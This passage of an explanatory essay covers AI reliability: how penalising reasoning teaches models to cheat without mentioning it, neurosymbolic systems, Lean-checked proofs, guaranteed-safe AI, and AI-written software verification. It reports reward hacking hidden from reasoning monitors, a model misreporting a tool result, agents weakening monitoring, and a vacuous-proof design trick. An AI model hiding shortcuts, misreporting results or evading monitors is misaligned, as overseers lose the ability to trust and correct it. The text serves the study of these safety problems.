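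An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when developers penalise the reasoning. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.8 if its reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and cheating always works:

| What the model does | Average points for the test | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
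| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty more rewarding than open cheating, but silent cheating is more rewarding than either. When Baker and colleagues trained a model against the monitor, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Google found the same effect by accident and described it on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

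Developers who leave the reasoning alone still can't assume it explains the answer, but they can test whether it does by editing it. Say an assistant writes "the company wants benefits only, so I'll skip the fee" and then produces a summary without the fee. Experimenters can replace that sentence with "the user should know about the fee" and let the assistant continue. If the fee now appears, the reasoning had some influence on the summary. If the assistant still omits the fee, something other than that sentence is responsible, and experimenters will have to look for the cause in the activations.

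## Combining networks with programs and proofs

A network is hard to check largely because people have to work out afterwards what it did. Engineers can avoid some of this work by giving part of the task to an ordinary program, whose steps people can read and sometimes prove correct. A neurosymbolic system combines a trained network with explicit symbolic parts in this way. How much the program can guarantee depends on where it is used in the system.

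### Where the program goes

In the simplest arrangement, the network calls a program as a tool. Suppose a customer wants to leave a 24-month contract after 17 months, and the cancellation fee is 60% of the remaining payments of 35 a month. In a method called PAL (program-aided language model), one of several that Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes, a language model first translates the question into Python code, which here amounts to

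fee = 0.6 × (24 − 17) × 35

Python runs the code and returns 147, and the model puts that number into a sentence for the customer. The multiplication is reliable, but the steps before and after it aren't. If the model takes 17 to be the number of months remaining, Python returns 357 without an error message. The model can also misreport a correct result, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its calculation tool.

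A symbolic program can instead run the whole system and call a network for one task. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to search. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used a conventional program to search possible moves and networks to pick out the promising ones. If each position has 200 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 1.6 billion sequences, but only 625 if a network narrows each choice to five moves. The program guarantees that every move is legal, but it may never examine a brilliant move that the network has scored too low.

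The roboticist Jiayuan Mao uses a network to recognise the objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao, quoted in Scientific American, says a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The combined system needs a tenth as many for the same accuracy, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This makes sense because the algorithm doesn't have to learn what "behind" implies from examples.

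The strongest guarantees come from using the program as a checker, like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed. The program accepts or rejects each complete answer, and after a rejection the network gets the error message and tries again. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network being reliable.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs. A proof in Lean is an expression, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If p is a proof of P, and h is a proof that P implies Q, then the expression "h p" is a proof of Q. The kernel confirms this by checking that h takes a proof of P and that p is one. If a language model writes "h r", where r is a proof of something other than P, the kernel rejects it. The kernel's check depends only on the form of the expressions, as the rules do in Newell and Simon's kind of system.

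Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models, since it doesn't matter if they make things up. A bad proof wastes only the time spent on it. If each attempt at a step independently has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a large-scale use of the method. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to put the proof into Lean, expecting it to take years. Claude, working largely on its own, finished a complete Lean proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving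 29,500 intermediate theorems.

People have to confirm that the statement at the end is Fermat's theorem and that the definitions it uses are standard, but they don't have to read the 13 million lines. Confirming this is easy here because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree about what it means.

### Who gets the credit

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models write and edit software. After its source code leaked, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) that it was a success for neurosymbolic AI. He cites a component called print.ts, which has 3,167 lines and is largely if-then conditions, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Marcus thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised the design at once, though he also calls the symbolic code "a mess". He thinks Claude Code is better than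 earlier systems because of this symbolic code, not because of larger networks.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning and that scaling them up won't be enough. They consider combined systems the most promising route for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust. They also call the field a "broad church", and that breadth makes it hard to say what result would count against it.

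Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, disagrees. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human insights into machines, and that general methods of search and learning have overtaken these efforts as computers got faster. Asked about neurosymbolic AI in 2025, he said that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

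Sutton's objection applies more strongly to the hand-written conditions in print.ts, which a better model might make unnecessary, than to Lean's kernel. The kernel contains only the rules for what counts as a proof, not advice on how to find one, so a network that searches for proofs and learns from whether the kernel accepts them fits Sutton's essay rather well, as does AlphaGo's search.

The number of branches in print.ts doesn't show how much they contribute, since any large program has many. To find out, one would have to compare the results with those from the same model in a simpler program and from a weaker model in the same program. A reader who replied to Marcus pointed out that developers put simple text-matching filters around GPT-3, so by a loose enough standard chatbots have been neurosymbolic almost from the start.

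Other critics object that calling a program doesn't make a mind symbolic, any more than owning a calculator changes how a person thinks. Developers could train a model on the programs it writes and their results until it can give the answers without running anything. It might then behave the same with no symbolic part outside the network. Finding out whether it had one inside would take the kind of experiment that found variables in Llama3-70B. Claude Code's success is therefore evidence about engineering, but it doesn't show how networks or people think. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, also quoted in Scientific American, says "I'll do anything that makes my robots better" and finds the whole argument a distraction.

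*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests AlexNot, a program without a neural network, on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It keeps and varies the better candidates, guided by hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting.

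AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of about $0.000035 each. Case and Danger rank this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, although those entries were scored on a private set of puzzles. Combined with the contest's best neural entry, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the leaderboard. These scores are far below the best today. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes a verified score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Its advantages are that it is very cheap to run and that a person can read every step.

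### Guaranteed-safe AI

Lean can check a theorem about numbers, but an AI system's developers also want to know what it will do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proof to such questions. They think testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers can miss a serious flaw. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three components, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

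- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the car, it covers braking distances, road conditions and the ways pedestrians might move.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of hitting someone on a journey must stay below a stated limit.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can check. If it can't find a full proof, it may still establish an upper limit on the chance of failure.

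The network that drives the car can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

A proof of this kind is no better than its world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

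*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, compares guaranteed-safe AI with the models structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. It objects that guaranteed-safe AI would go far beyond these methods, because its supporters hope to derive very strong guarantees from a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the worry that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so a dangerous system would show that good enough models are possible.

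The last of these answers is the weakest. A system might plan well using a model encoded in its weights that nobody could inspect or use in a proof. The system would also need only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do.

The UK has funded the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect. In a revised plan, ARIA says frontier AI has advanced faster than it expected. The agency has moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning AI models into the programme's work on tools for modelling and proof.

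A 2026 call under the programme funds teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of these projects, Keystone, which involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a checker can reject whatever the AI gets wrong. Proving such software correct is a more achievable goal than proving what an AI system will do to the world, but a much narrower one.

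Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has a related proposal called Scientist AI, and founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. A Scientist AI would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it, and could act as a guard for another system. It would consider many theories at once and weight each by how well the data support it:

P(harm | action) = sum over theories T of P(harm | action, T) × P(T | data)

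Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, while another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 30% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, but it would allow the action if it used only the more probable theory.

Nobody can do this sum over all possible theories, so Bengio's approach trains a network to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the network's estimate to converge to the right answer as training continues. By their own standards, that falls short of a strong guarantee, which requires a known limit on the error after a finite amount of computation. Without that limit, we can't tell how wrong a guard's estimate might be when it has to allow or block an action.

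### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proof has advanced much faster for ordinary software. The best-known older achievement is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that was verified at an expense few companies could justify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

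In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that AI can now find and exploit software bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude's task was to replace each sample of inputs with a proof about all of them:

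for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so no fuzzer can test them all, but a finite proof can cover them all. For example, a loop might read an input of length n one byte at a time, with a counter i that starts at 0, goes up by 1 on each pass, and ends the loop when it reaches n. Because i starts at 0 and only increases, it is never negative. Each read happens only when i is less than n, so every read falls inside the input, whatever n is.

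EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries. They apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of Linux. A library could still crash when several threads use it at once or in a function that no test calls, and it could return wrong answers without crashing.

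Within those limits, the project was large, and it took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026, in Russian) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof checker, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

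The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires on every input, whereas a program that always printed "hello" would pass the no-crash test. But AI has begun to prove stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published standard.

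*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof to verify security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. Lean's kernel can check the proofs alone, but they rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to review and trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

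Both projects worked on compiled machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete Linux program on the processors in most PCs. Leip explains that working on machine code avoids relying on the compiler, which can introduce mistakes into a program whose source code was proved correct.

### What a cheap proof proves

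As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using an example from a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The benchmark gave a system the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The system translated the step but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem, which the kernel would correctly accept.

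Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. They also warn that rewarding an agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken statements it can't prove.

Memory safety is a good target because engineers can state it exactly, and in nearly the same words for every program:

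whenever the program reads or writes address a, a lies in a block of memory that the program currently holds

A model of the processor gives each of these terms a precise meaning. Many other faults have no such general description. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a particular program's unwritten rules and that automated tools rarely detect. For example, an online shop that applies a discount twice doesn't crash, and only someone who knows the shop's policy can tell that the discount is wrong.

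"No reply deceives the user" is even harder to state exactly. Even the broadest logical definition of deception forbade a harmless bluff and allowed a harmful omission. Suppose the developers choose a simpler requirement, that the assistant's summary must state the fee if its record of beliefs contains "this contract has a fee". An AI system that both designs the assistant and writes the proof can prove that this requirement holds by designing an assistant that never records anything about fees. The condition is then never met, so the theorem is vacuously true, like the one about 3ˣ = 5.

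A better specification would refer to what the user ends up believing, which requires a world model that includes the user. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. That can work for a pedestrian, since a car can leave room for a step in any direction, but it works badly for belief, because some reader might misunderstand any given sentence. If the model allows every possible misunderstanding, the verifier has to reject every reply. If it leaves some out, the guarantee doesn't cover people who misunderstand in those ways.

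Developers can still prove useful things about the system around the assistant:

| Property | Can engineers state it exactly? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's software never reads or writes outside its own memory | Yes | Whether its replies are honest |
| The software computes exactly what the network's weights specify | Yes | Whether those weights produce deceptive replies |
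| Every summary contains the fee from the company's records | Yes | Whether the records are right and the customer notices the fee |
| The assistant can't switch off its monitor | Yes, for a given computer system | Whether the monitor recognises deception |
| No reply deceives the user | No | |

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* considers the second row a promising target because a transformer is a well-defined mathematical function, even though the fast software that runs it is complicated. The fourth row would have been useful to OpenAI when its agents weakened the company's monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and expects it to secure many vulnerable components without removing every risk.

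AI may also help with the last row. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates give different answers. Given two definitions of deception, a system might find that only one of them counts a surprise party as deception, or a doctor who waits for a patient's family to arrive before giving bad news. People would then have to decide which definition gets the case right, and Lean can't check that decision.
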